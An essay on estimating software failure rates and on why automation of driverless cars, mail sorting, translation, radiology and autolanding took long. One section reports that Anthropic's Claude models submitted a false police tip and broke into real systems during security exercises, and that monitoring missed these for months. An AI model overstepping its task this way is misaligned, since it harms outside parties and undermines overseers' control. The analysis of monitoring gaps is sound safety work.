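Nobody knows the individual rates, but a tester can estimate r(T) without them. The probability that a fault appears exactly once in T miles is λT × e^(−λT), which is T times its contribution to r(T). The expected number of kinds seen exactly once is therefore T × r(T), so

r(T) ≈ (kinds of fault seen exactly once) / T

Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, his wartime codebreaking colleague.

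Suppose a fleet drives 10 million miles without any software changes and fails 90 times, or nine times per million miles. The engineers trace the failures to 40 kinds of fault. Of these, 25 appeared once, eight appeared twice, and the other seven together caused 49 failures. If the engineers repair all 40, the estimated failure rate is 25 per 10 million miles, or 2.5 per million. Repairing every known fault would remove only about 72% of the failures.

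The standard error of the estimate is √(n₁ + 2n₂)/T, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of kinds of failure seen once and twice. Here it is 0.64 per million miles, so the 95% interval is about 1.2 to 3.8. The developer can check the estimate by driving another two million miles with the repaired software, which should reveal about five failures of new kinds.

The software must stay the same while the tester counts failures. If engineers repaired each fault as soon as it appeared, all 40 kinds would appear exactly once, and the formula would give four failures per million miles instead of 2.5. But leaving a dangerous fault on public roads just to count how often it recurs would be wrong. The developer could instead repair the cars and run the old software on their recordings. The developer could also count how many new kinds appear in the last million miles, although that estimate is less precise.

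The estimate also counts severe and minor failures alike. A tester can count severe failures separately, but may have seen none. The formula then gives zero, whereas the zero-failure bound for 10 million miles is 0.3 severe failures per million miles.

### What each nine costs

How fast the failure rate falls depends on how many faults there are at each level of rarity. Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, work out what happens if the faults are spread evenly over orders of magnitude. Suppose 23 kinds of fault occur between once in a million and once in 10 million miles, another 23 between once in 10 million and once in 100 million, and so on. The sum then simplifies to

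r(T) ≈ 10/T

After 10 million miles of driving and repair, the car fails about once per million miles. After 100 million miles, it fails about once per 10 million. Each tenfold drop in the failure rate requires ten times as many total miles, but only about 23 more repairs.

A fleet that drives 10 million miles a year would reach one failure per million miles after one year, one per 10 million after ten years, and one per 100 million after a hundred years. If the fleet grows so that its total mileage doubles every year, its failure rate falls tenfold every 3.3 years.

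The growth in the fleet's driving makes each journey safer but doesn't reduce the number of failures per year. The failure rate halves every year while the distance driven doubles, so the fleet has about seven failures of new kinds each year.

If rarer faults are more numerous, progress is slower. Suppose each tenfold step in rarity contains m times as many kinds of fault as the step before. The failure rate then falls in proportion to T^−(1 − log₁₀ m), which gives these costs:

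| Kinds of fault in each rarer step, compared with the step before | Increase in exposure for one nine |
|---|---|
| Half as many | × 6 |
| The same number | × 10 |
| Twice as many | × 27 |
| Three times as many | × 82 |
| Five times as many | × 2,100 |

If there are ten times as many kinds of fault at each tenfold drop in frequency, the rarer faults together cause as many failures as the more common ones at the step before, and fixing the common faults hardly helps.

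Koopman warned in 2018 that surprises on the road might have such a heavy tail that developers could not make a car safe enough by driving it and fixing each failure they found. Suppose two cars each fail once per million miles. The first has 50 kinds of fault that each occur once in 50 million miles, and the second has 50,000 kinds that each occur once in 50 billion miles. After 200 million miles of driving and repair, the first car's failure rate has fallen by 98% and the second car's by 0.4%.

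Koopman's argument depends on which of these cars a real car resembles, and developers can find out which from their own records. In 200 million miles without repairs, the first car would have about four kinds of fault that appeared exactly once. The second would have about 200, because almost every failure would be new. Outsiders cannot make this comparison from crash reports, because the reports do not group failures by the fault that caused them.

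### A limit based on the number of faults

Bishop and Bloomfield also derive a limit on the failure rate that requires no knowledge of how rare the faults are. A fault contributes most to r(T) when its rate is 1/T, and its contribution is then 1/(eT). If the system started with N faults,

r(T) ≤ N/(eT)

With 100 faults and 10 million hours of use, the limit is 3.7 failures per million hours. The same system would need about 37 billion hours of use and repair to bring the limit down to the aviation target of one failure per billion hours.

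This is a limit on the average failure rate, not a 95% bound for a particular program. A fault with a rate of 1/T has a 37% chance of remaining, and if it does, it contributes the full 1/T. The limit also assumes the worst case, in which every fault has the same rate. If the fault rates are spread evenly over five orders of magnitude, the limit is about four times too high. In *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield get a lower limit by assuming that the logarithms of the fault rates follow a bell curve.

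The developer has to estimate N separately, for example from the length of the program. The formula also gives a minimum for N if the remaining rate is known. In the example with 40 known kinds of fault, a remaining rate of 25/T implies that the car started with at least 25e, or about 68, kinds of fault, so at least 28 are still unknown.

Bishop and Bloomfield compared the limit with several sets of failure records. In one experiment on three programs with 31 faults in total, most of the times between failures were at least as long as the theory predicted. One was much shorter because an earlier repair had introduced a fault.

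Tropico-R, a telephone exchange system, was at times more than ten times as reliable as the limit required, but it became less reliable after long use, apparently because engineers were installing it at new sites with different configurations. A refined version of the theory, which also uses the initial failure rate, came within a factor of three when predicting the improvement from about one failure a day to one a year.

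These comparisons are an easier test than a real forecast, because Bishop and Bloomfield already knew how many faults had appeared in each system. For the telephone exchange, they set N at 1.5 times that number. A developer would have to choose N before release. But the limit is proportional to N, so a developer who underestimates N by half will get a limit half as high as it should be.

### How fast real programs improved

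Edward Adams (1984) did the study of IBM products that Zhao recalls, and Littlewood reproduces its figures. The table shows Adams's figures for the first of the nine products, with the share of failures that each group of faults would cause.

| Average time between failures from one fault | Share of faults | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 34.2% | 0.7% |
| 1,600 years | 28.8% | 1.7% |
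| 500 years | 17.8% | 3.4% |
| 160 years | 10.3% | 6.3% |
| 50 years | 5.0% | 9.6% |
| 16 years | 2.1% | 12.7% |
| 5 years | 1.2% | 23.1% |
| 1.6 years | 0.7% | 42.5% |

Fewer than 2% of the faults cause about two-thirds of the failures, so early repairs help a great deal. Among the more common faults, those that are ten times rarer are three to five times as numerous.

Suppose a program starts with 100 faults in these proportions, and engineers repair each one when it first appears. The next table shows how the failure rate would fall, with Bishop and Bloomfield's limit for comparison. Running time is the total for all machines.

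| Running time | Failures per year of running | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.04 | None |
| 10 years | 0.31 | 3.7 |
| 100 years | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 years | 0.020 | 0.037 |
| 10,000 years | 0.0010 | 0.0037 |

The first nine takes about 100 years of running and 19 repairs. The second takes until about year 2,000 and another 50 repairs, so the total exposure grows 20-fold instead of tenfold. The third takes only five times as much exposure again, because the table has no faults that cause failures less than once in 5,000 years, though the real products may well have had some.

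Another of Littlewood's examples shows a similar slowdown. Engineers tested and repaired a command and control system until it had failed 130 times. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, from 6,380 to 74,364 seconds, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054 seconds. If that trend continued, adding one nine, a tenfold increase in the estimated time to the next failure, would require about 80 times as much total testing. Littlewood reports that every data set his research centre had analysed showed diminishing returns.

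He explains this with two effects. As a program improves, the next fault takes longer to find, and repairing it helps less because it was causing fewer failures.

Reliability growth models extend such trends by fitting a curve to the failures seen so far and using it to predict the failure rate after later repairs. Littlewood notes that no model is accurate for every program, but an analyst can check how well each one predicted the failures already recorded.

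Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an experiment on six programs. One program, A1, failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair, on 0.26% after the third and on 0.08% after the sixth. The line they fitted to the logarithms of these rates implied that each repair cut the failure rate by a factor of about four. A constant factor per repair is another version of the even spread over orders of magnitude.

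At that pace, A1 would need 23 repairs to meet a flight software target of one failure in a billion 10-hour missions. If each test took a tenth of a second, finding the 23rd fault alone would take 340,000 years on average. Across the six programs, the number of repairs needed ranged from nine to 58, and the time to find the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

The number of repairs A1 still needs is very uncertain. Its last three repairs each cut the failure rate by a factor of only 1.5, and at that slower pace A1 would need about 65 more repairs instead of 17. But the wait for the last fault would only about triple. A fault that causes failures at close to the permitted rate takes about as long to appear as the target implies, no matter how few faults come before it.

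The wait is shorter if a system receives only one input a minute and engineers can test it at 1,000 times that rate. Butler and Finelli calculated that finding the last fault would then take 19 to 66 years, depending on the program.

Fuzzers, which run a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to look for crashes, provide much more data. In 2020 Böhme and Falk reported on tests of almost 300 open-source programs. Twice as many machines found the same faults in half the time, but finding each additional fault in a fixed time required exponentially more machines. One would expect this if the rates at which inputs trigger the faults were spread evenly over orders of magnitude.

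A fuzzer that has found no crash might still find one if it ran a little longer. Böhme and colleagues estimate this residual risk by counting the parts of the program that the inputs reach. They argue that the chance of the next input reaching a new part of the program is an upper limit on the chance that it reveals a new fault. Suppose that, out of 10 million random inputs, 50 parts of the program were each reached by exactly one. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next input reaches a new part is then 50 in 10 million, or five in a million.

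However, many fuzzers concentrate on variations of inputs that recently reached new code. A fault that was almost impossible to trigger at first can then become much easier to trigger, so its rate λ is no longer constant. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz reported in 2021 that the usual risk estimates are far too low in this case. An engineer who relied on them might stop after a small fraction of the testing time needed to reach the target risk.

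As with red teaming, a fuzzer's results do not give a failure rate in service, because its inputs differ from those in real use.

### Bad repairs and changing conditions

The model assumes that every repair works and adds no new faults. Littlewood considers this the most serious objection to using reliability growth models for safety-critical software, because there is no limit to how much harm a bad repair can do.

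Bishop and Bloomfield are less worried about the long run, since further use will reveal a new fault just as it revealed the old ones. Both views can be right. Suppose a car has reached 0.1 failures per million miles when a repair adds a fault that occurs once in a million miles. The failure rate is now 11 times as high. A fleet that drives four million miles a week would probably find the fault within a few days, so the long-term trend would hardly change. But anyone who used the trend to approve the new version on its release day would have badly underestimated its failure rate.

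Engineers also sometimes need several failures to identify the cause, or several attempts to repair it, as with Waymo and the school buses. If each fault causes d failures before engineers remove it, Bishop and Bloomfield's limit rises to dN/(eT).

The model's fault rates also depend on the operational profile, so Bishop and Bloomfield expect the failure rate to jump whenever the system is put to a new use, then fall again.

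Failures never run out if new faults keep appearing. Suppose new road layouts, vehicles and signs create 12 new kinds of fault a year, and each causes one failure before engineers repair it. The fleet will eventually have about 12 such failures a year, however many miles it has already driven. From then on, the rate per mile can fall only if the fleet drives more miles each year.

### What counts as one kind of fault

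The Good–Turing estimate depends on how the tester groups failures. In the example with 90 failures, a tester who treated each failure as unique would count 90 kinds seen once and estimate that the repairs had left the failure rate unchanged at nine per million miles. A tester who called them all "driving errors" would count one kind seen 90 times and estimate that no failures remain.

Failures belong in the same group if one repair would prevent them all. A car's collisions with fallen ladders and with fallen sofas, for example, are one kind of fault if a single repair would stop both, and two kinds if each needs its own. The tester often cannot know this in advance, but can check after an attempted repair whether failures from that group come back.

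Anthropic faced this kind of problem when its Claude models took unintended actions on real websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) divides the cases into four categories, one of which is submitting a sensitive form when the model should not have. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Its instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and entering personal data, but not submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that in another case, a model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission.

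Clearer instructions might have prevented the false tip, but they might not help with a model that submits a form when it should stop. If these were the only two cases, a tester who used Anthropic's category would count one kind of fault seen twice, while a tester who grouped faults by the fix they need might count two kinds, each seen once.

Learned systems complicate the grouping further, because training on a few failures can also correct others that nobody has seen. Suppose the developer of the car with 40 known faults retrains it on pictures of ladders and sofas, and it learns to avoid every other kind of road debris too. If unseen kinds of debris accounted for one of the 2.5 remaining failures per million miles, the rate would fall to 1.5 without any more driving. The rule that each additional nine requires ten times the exposure would then be too pessimistic.

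There is some evidence of this for language models. Anthropic investigated four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. One cause was what it calls biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing its task. More alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a test that Anthropic had kept separate from the training.

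Anthropic also built a simulated version of a security exercise that the model could solve only by attacking outside systems. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. This is a substantial improvement, but it reduces failures by a factor of only about 2.7, which is less than half a nine of reliability (a full nine is a tenfold reduction). Anthropic also deliberately created the conditions for failure, so the result does not show whether training would reduce failures that occur once in a million tasks by the same proportion.

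Retraining can also make unseen faults more common. The developer cannot tell from the old counts whether the benefits outweigh this, and would have to count again with the retrained system.

### Failures that nobody notices for months

Another assumption is that someone notices every failure. Anthropic's model sent the false police tip on 18 July 2026, while carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic didn't discover it until 28 September, 72 days later. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

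The police had not noticed the tip either. Fortune reports that the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to them. This kept detectives from wasting time on it, but it also meant the police could not report the failure to Anthropic.

One of the break-ins during security exercises took even longer to find. It happened in January 2026, but when Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its models' work for a report in July, the search left out the set that contained it. Anthropic found that set in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an outside research group. By then it had released newer models than the one involved, so it was too late to use the discovery to correct that model before release.

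Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. Software looked for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the software flagged. The scan found all four known break-ins and no others of similar severity. Four cases are too few to show that the scan is reliable, because a scan that caught only 47% of such incidents would still have a 5% chance of finding all four. Anthropic also knew about these four before it ran the scan, so they are not an independent test of whether the scan can find new ones.

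These were failures in testing and internal work, so they don't show how often Claude fails for customers. Anthropic also believes the actions in its October report had minimal impact. But the delays show that a developer can have a record of a failure for months without counting it.

A failure that someone finds late can still enter the count, though the fault may cause more failures in the meantime. At one failure a day, a 72-day delay would mean 72 failures. Failures that nobody ever notices distort the estimate, just as they weaken the zero-failure bound. If testers notice only a share d of failures, the remaining failure rate is

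r(T) ≈ (kinds noticed exactly once) / (dT)

In the example with 25 kinds seen once in 10 million miles, if the monitoring noticed only one failure in ten, 25 failures per million miles would remain rather than 2.5. The tester could not tell this from the counts alone, because a system with fewer faults and perfect monitoring could produce the same counts. One way to estimate d is to plant known failures in the records and measure what fraction the monitoring finds, provided the planted failures are as hard to spot as real ones.

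After the October cases, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This prevents even faults that nobody has found yet from affecting real websites during those tests. But Anthropic will also learn less from the tests about how its models behave on the live internet.

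## Automation that started fast and finished slowly

Engineers can often automate most of a task quickly, because a few kinds of cases make up most of the work. The rare cases can then take decades. This happened with driverless cars, machines that read postal addresses, and machine translation. Radiologists have kept their jobs partly for reasons unrelated to software failures. Aircraft makers achieved very reliable automatic landing by making the task easier.

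### Driverless cars

In March 2004 the US military research agency DARPA offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could cross the desert from Barstow, California, to Primm, Nevada. None of the 15 finalists managed it. MIT Technology Review's *Champion Robot Car Declared* (2007) reports that the course was 150 miles long and that the best vehicle covered about seven. In October 2005 five vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course, according to DARPA. Stanford's vehicle won in 6 hours 53 minutes, averaging 19 miles per hour.

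In November 2007 DARPA held a race for driverless vehicles on a former air force base, where they had to merge, overtake, park and cross junctions among other moving cars. DARPA received 89 applications and invited 35 teams to the qualifying event. Six vehicles finished the race, and Carnegie Mellon's came first after just over four hours.

The best vehicles had gone from seven miles of desert to city-style traffic in under four years. But the rules excluded pedestrians and traffic lights, and each finisher drove only about 60 miles. Even if all six had driven perfectly, the rule of three would have given an upper bound no lower than one failure per 120 miles. In fact, two of them, from Cornell and MIT, collided at low speed.

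Companies then began to announce dates for driverless cars on public roads.

| Date | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| September 2012 | Google's Sergey Brin: ordinary people will ride in self-driving cars within five years | Waymo, Google's former project, opened driverless rides to the public in October 2020 |
| August 2013 | Nissan: affordable self-driving cars in several models by 2020 | Nissan sold none by then |
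| October 2016 | Tesla's Elon Musk: a car will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | No such drive took place by then |
| November 2017 | General Motors: a large robotaxi service in dense cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise opened to the public in San Francisco in 2022 |
| March 2018 | Waymo: up to 20,000 Jaguars, joining the fleet from 2020, could serve a million trips a day | Waymo gave about 57,000 rides a day in February 2026 |
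| April 2019 | Musk: more than a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla began a small service in Austin in June 2025, with employees on board |

Cruise had one of the largest driverless services in the United States when a rare combination of events stopped it. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over, which is sensible after most minor crashes, and dragged her about 20 feet underneath it.

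California's vehicle regulator suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise halted its driverless cars nationwide two days later. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. It did so partly because of the technical failure, but also because Cruise had lost the regulator's trust and General Motors did not want to pay for years of further expansion.

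Waymo kept going and now operates in 15 US cities (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). It gave 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as the year before. In late October 2026, it was adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage across Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

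The service is still small nationally. Americans drive more than three trillion miles a year, and Waymo's four million miles a week are about one in every 16,000 of those. The cars are also concentrated in a few cities. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces Bloomberg's estimates of the fleet in each city: more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles, more than 500 in Phoenix, and only dozens each in Denver and San Antonio.

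People also still help the cars. Waymo wouldn't tell Senator Markey how often its cars request help, but it reports remote-assistance stops to a California regulator. Hubbard counts 161,824 of these stops in the state between July and September 2026, or about one every 206 miles. The stops are far more frequent than crashes, but the count doesn't show how many would have ended badly without help.

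Expansion takes money and permission as well as better software. Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months in 2026, and its weekly rides in California fell over the summer before reaching a record in September. It also needed the regulator's approval in August to expand across 18 Californian counties. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo and other businesses lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter. Waymo raised $16 billion from investors in February and borrowed $5 billion in October.

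In February, when Waymo served six metropolitan areas, it planned to enter more than 20 additional cities during 2026. By the end of October it had reached 15 cities, which was rapid growth but well short of the plan. Waymo also opens new cities gradually. It started serving San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa earlier in the year, but not everyone there could use the service at first. On 14 October, Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced that anyone in the three cities could now order a ride.

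### Reading addresses on American mail

Before the US Postal Service had machines that could read addresses, a large sorting machine needed 17 operators to look at the letters and type in ZIP codes. In 1982 the service installed its first optical character reader, which read the line with the city, state and ZIP code and printed a barcode on the envelope. Cheaper machines could then sort the letter by its barcode at every later stage. By the end of 1984 the service had 252 readers in 118 centres, and they were nearly four times as productive as the older machines, according to its own history, *Distribution Technology in the Postal Service* (2003).

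The machines could read printed addresses but not most handwriting. In 1988 the Postal Service adopted a plan to sort nearly all letters automatically, yet in 1997 its machines still recognised fewer than 2% of handwritten addresses.

When one of the service's machines could not read an address, it sent a picture of the envelope to a remote encoding centre, where a worker typed in the missing information. The machine had already printed an identification tag on the back of the letter, so the computer could match the answer to the right envelope. The first of 55 centres opened in Salt Lake City in 1994, according to The Postal Record (2022), the letter carriers' union magazine. At their peak the centres employed about 32,000 people.

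The table combines the Postal Service's 2003 history with USPS's *The Postal Service’s digital detectives are marking a milestone* (2024). The last images-per-year figure is the daily number multiplied by 365.

| Period | Addresses read by machine | Encoding centres | Staff | Images per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990s | Under half | 55 at the peak | 32,000 | 24 billion |
| 2003 | Over 87%, and about 80% of handwritten ones | 20 | 11,000 | 6 billion |
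| 2024 | About 99% | 1 | Over 730 | 840 million |

The handwriting recognition rate rose from under 2% to about 80% in six years, and the service closed 35 centres in three years. Progress then slowed. The share of addresses that the machines could not read fell from about 13% in 2003 to 1% in 2024, a little more than a tenfold improvement in 21 years.

That improvement came partly from better software and partly from people sending far fewer handwritten letters. Suppose machines can read 99.5% of printed addresses and 90% of handwritten ones. If handwritten letters fall from 20% of the mail to 5%, the share of mail the machines can't read drops from 2.4% to about 1% with no change in the software.

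These figures measure coverage, not how often the machines misread an address. The Postal Service's history doesn't give that rate, but it describes one cause of these errors. The software has to find the address among everything else on the envelope before reading it. If it picks the wrong block of text, the letter may go back to the sender.

The Postal Service built a national address database so that it could match what the software read to known addresses. It gave bulk mailers a discount for printing barcodes themselves, so the software no longer had to read the addresses on many letters. It also paid software suppliers according to how much they raised the reading rate and reduced errors. By 2002 it was sorting 94.5% of letters by machine and 5.5% by hand. Its engineers accepted that at some point handling one more unusual kind of mail costs more than it saves.

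Experience with letters helped the service automate large envelopes and magazines faster. It installed new sorting machines for them between 1999 and 2002, and automated about 90% of that mail in two and a half years, compared with nearly a decade for letters. Managers no longer needed a separate organisation to introduce the machines, and suppliers could reuse much of the software for reading addresses.

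The Postal Service meant the encoding centres to be temporary. When it announced the closure of nine in 1999, its vice president John Rapp expected more to close but thought computers might never be able to read some mail, according to Route Fifty's *Postal Service's upgrades of electronic mail readers exceed target goals* (1999). More did close, as he expected, and since 2014 only the Salt Lake City centre has been left, but in 2024 it was still receiving 2.3 million images a day. It had also taken over difficult work from the closed centres, including mail for people who had moved.

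### Machine translation

On 7 January 1954 IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a computer that translated more than 60 Russian sentences into English. The program used six rules and a vocabulary of 250 words, according to IBM's *701 Translator* (1954). Leon Dostert, the Georgetown linguist who led the work, said machines might translate important subject areas in several languages within "five, perhaps three years".

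The program attached number codes to words and word endings. For example, the Russian stem *ugl-* can mean "coal" or "angle", and the program used the code on the ending that followed to choose between them. Another rule reversed two words, so that the Russian equivalent of "general major" became "major general".

The demonstration avoided most of what makes translation difficult. *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) explains that most of the sentences were about chemistry and repeated a few patterns, such as obtaining gasoline from crude oil or iron from ore. Each Russian dictionary entry had at most two English equivalents. The linguists chose the sentences and wrote the rules together, so the result could not be used to estimate how often the program would fail on an ordinary Russian article.

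The philosopher and linguist Bar-Hillel (1960) estimated in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* that by 1958 about 200 to 250 people were working full-time on machine translation, at a cost of roughly $3 million a year. He thought early success had misled researchers, who had solved many problems quickly because they were the easy ones.

In an appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Bar-Hillel used the sentence "The box was in the pen" in a story about a boy who finds his toy box. A reader knows that a toy box fits in a playpen but not in a writing pen. Bar-Hillel argued that no program could work this out from the surrounding words, and that the idea of giving a computer the general knowledge it needed was absurd.

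Bar-Hillel also explained why progress looked greater than it was. Suppose the words of a 20-word Russian sentence allow tens of thousands of combinations of English meanings. A program that settles all but four words, and leaves three choices for each of those, cuts the number to 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 81. That eliminates more than 99% of the combinations, but someone who picks one of the 81 at random will almost certainly get the sentence wrong. Bar-Hillel expected the last 20% of the work to take many times as much effort as the first 80%, and a few percent to remain impossible.

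He advised letting the computer produce a draft and having a human correct it. He warned against programs that produced smooth text and got about 95% of it right, because readers might not notice the mistakes in the other 5%. He preferred a clumsy draft that let the editor see where the program's output was uncertain.

Six years later ALPAC, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, reached a similar conclusion. *Language and Machines* (1966) found that nobody had produced useful machine translations of general scientific text without human editing. Georgetown's project had needed editors in 1962, and the edited translations cost more and took slightly longer than ordinary human ones. In one test, people who read unedited machine translations of physics papers were 21% slower than those who read human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower.

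The committee printed recent samples from four translation programs beside sentences from the 1954 demonstration. The old sentences were easier to read because researchers were now giving the programs real articles on space biology, not because the programs had become worse.

There was also little economic reason to continue. About 500 translators had registered for work with the employment service in Washington, which had no requests for a full-time translator. The National Academies' *Automatic Language Processing and Computational Linguistics* reported that the government had spent about $20 million on machine translation and related subjects in ten years, more than it spent on all its translation in a year. After the report, American funding for machine translation mostly ended.

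Narrow uses came first. From 1977 a Canadian program called METEO translated weather bulletins, which have a small vocabulary and repeat the same kinds of sentence. Humans had to correct only a small part of its output. General translation without an editor became common much later. Google's free translation service launched in 2006 and had more than 500 million users ten years later. For everyday text, where users tolerate mistakes, automation therefore took 50 to 60 years from the 1954 demonstration instead of Dostert's three to five.

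Current language models easily choose the right meaning of "pen" in the toy box example, which Bar-Hillel thought no imaginable program could do. It took more than half a century and a method he did not foresee. Models learn much of the necessary general knowledge from enormous amounts of text, so nobody has to write it down as rules.

Machine translation is now often as good as professional work, even in some medical settings. *Comparative Evaluation of Machine Translation Accuracy of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (2026) tested Google Translate and ChatGPT-4o on 53 sets of instructions written by doctors. Professional interpreters rated the translations without knowing which were machine-made. In Spanish, Portuguese and Chinese, both programs scored within half a point of the professionals on a five-point scale for completeness, meaning and severity of errors. They scored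 worse for fluency in Spanish and Portuguese. The rates of clinically significant errors showed no clear difference, but 53 texts are too few to measure a low rate. Even if a program had made no such errors in a language, the upper 95% confidence limit on its true error rate would have been about 6%, by the rule of three.

In *Evaluating the Safety and Impact of Large Language Model Spanish Translations* (2026), doctors gave machine translations to 43 Spanish-speaking patients, and a Spanish-speaking physician checked each one within a day. The study reports one clinically significant error. The model had translated "driving" as *conducción*, which has several meanings in Spanish, much like "pen" in Bar-Hillel's example. One error in 43 is compatible with a true rate from 0.06% to 12%.

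Results also depend on the language. Kong, Fernandez and colleagues found that ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate translated at least 90% of sentences correctly in Spanish and Chinese but did less well in Russian. If errors were independent, a ten-sentence set of instructions with 90% accuracy per sentence would be entirely correct only 35% of the time. But most mistakes are harmless, and the researchers put the potential for clinical harm at no more than 6%. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, which covered Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese, reports five potentially harmful errors from Google Translate and Microsoft Copilot combined and none from ChatGPT-4.

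All these studies used language models from 2024 or earlier, and newer models may well make fewer errors. But US federal regulations in the eCFR still require health providers to have a qualified human translator review a machine translation when the text is critical to a patient's rights or care, when accuracy is essential, or when the language is complex or technical.

Other institutions are now moving towards automation to save money. Ireland's Courts Service, which spends about €4 million a year on translation and interpreting, is considering using AI (Murphy, 2026, *Courts Service considers implementing AI translators in bid to save money*). A court interpreter's mistake can affect a verdict, so the courts would need evidence about rare errors, which the small medical studies do not provide.

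### Radiology

In November 2016 the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was obvious that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, though it might take ten. The ten years ended in November 2026, and hospitals are still short of radiologists.

Software had already been helping to read scans for almost two decades. In 1998 US regulators approved a program that marked suspicious spots on mammograms, and Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, soon began paying extra for its use. By 2008 radiologists used such programs on about three-quarters of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. Lehman and colleagues later compared more than 600,000 mammograms read with and without the software and found no benefit. Radiologists caught 85.3% of cancers with it and 87.3% without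 it. Hospitals had adopted the programs widely because insurers paid for them.

Deep learning produced much better software, but employment of radiologists kept rising. American radiology programmes offered a record 1,208 training places in 2025, according to an essay by Deena Mousa in the magazine *Works in Progress*. Radiologists' average income had reached $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. *The New York Times* reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic employed more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

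Use of AI grew over the same period. By 2025 US regulators had cleared more than 700 AI programs for radiology. In a 2024 survey by European radiologists, 48% of respondents used AI in their work, compared with 20% in 2018. Most of the programs look for one or a few conditions, or move urgent scans to the top of the list, and leave the report to a radiologist.

Some of the delay comes from technical failures. In 2018 Zech and colleagues trained a program to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays and tested it on scans from hospitals that had not supplied its training data. It did significantly worse on those scans in three of five comparisons. The program could also identify almost perfectly which hospital system a scan came from, so it could use the hospital as a clue instead of signs of disease. A program that reads every scan alone must also detect findings that nobody asked it to look for.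 The chest X-ray studies show that some programs can do this for a limited share of normal scans, but they do not support removing radiologists from reading the rest.

The law would keep radiologists involved even if the software never failed. American law requires a qualified physician to interpret every mammogram, and in 2026 British law still required a human to sign every X-ray report. American insurers mostly pay for a physician's reading, so a hospital that lets software read a scan alone may lose the fee. It may also be legally liable for any mistake.

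Hospitals can save much of the work without changing these rules. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, Hernström and colleagues (2025) used AI to decide whether each mammogram needed one radiologist or two. A radiologist still read every mammogram, but the number of readings fell by 44%, and the radiologists found 29% more cancers than in the group screened without AI.

Growing demand can offset such labor savings. Britain's Royal College of Radiologists reported that demand for CT and MRI reports grew by about 8% in 2024, while the number of radiologists grew by less than 5%. If software lets each radiologist report 20% more scans but the number of scans rises by 4% a year, after five years a hospital will need slightly more radiologists than before it bought the software. Employment figures are therefore weak evidence of how often the software fails.

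### Automatic landing

At the end of the Second World War, the British government set up a unit to work on blind landing. On 10 June 1965, after a long period of research, a British European Airways Trident touched down automatically at Heathrow with passengers on board. In January 1969 a French Caravelle made an automatic landing in fog on a passenger flight, and in 1972 British regulators approved the Trident for landings in thick fog.

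British regulators required that the automatic system cause no more than one fatal accident in ten million landings. Engineers could not have shown this by counting accidents, because under the rule of three they would have needed 30 million landings without a fatal accident. They relied mainly on making the task simple enough to analyse.

An automatic landing follows a straight, known path to a known runway. Radio transmitters on the ground mark the centre line and the angle of descent, and an altimeter measures the aircraft's height over the last few metres. Air traffic controllers keep other aircraft and vehicles out of the way. Pilots use the system only within set wind limits, and if anything looks wrong before touchdown, the aircraft can usually climb away and try again. The system doesn't have to recognise people or objects, as a driverless taxi does when it encounters a child in a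 costume.

Redundancy took care of equipment failures. The Trident had three control channels, and if one disagreed with the other two, the system disconnected it and carried on. The short duration of a landing makes this very effective. Suppose each channel fails once in 1,000 hours and the critical part of the landing lasts 30 seconds. The chance that a particular channel fails in that time is about 8 in a million. If failures are independent, the chance that at least two of the three fail is

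3 × (8.3 × 10^-6)² ≈ 2 × 10^-10

or two in ten billion landings. Independence is easier to defend for worn-out electronic parts than for programming errors, which several versions of a program can share.

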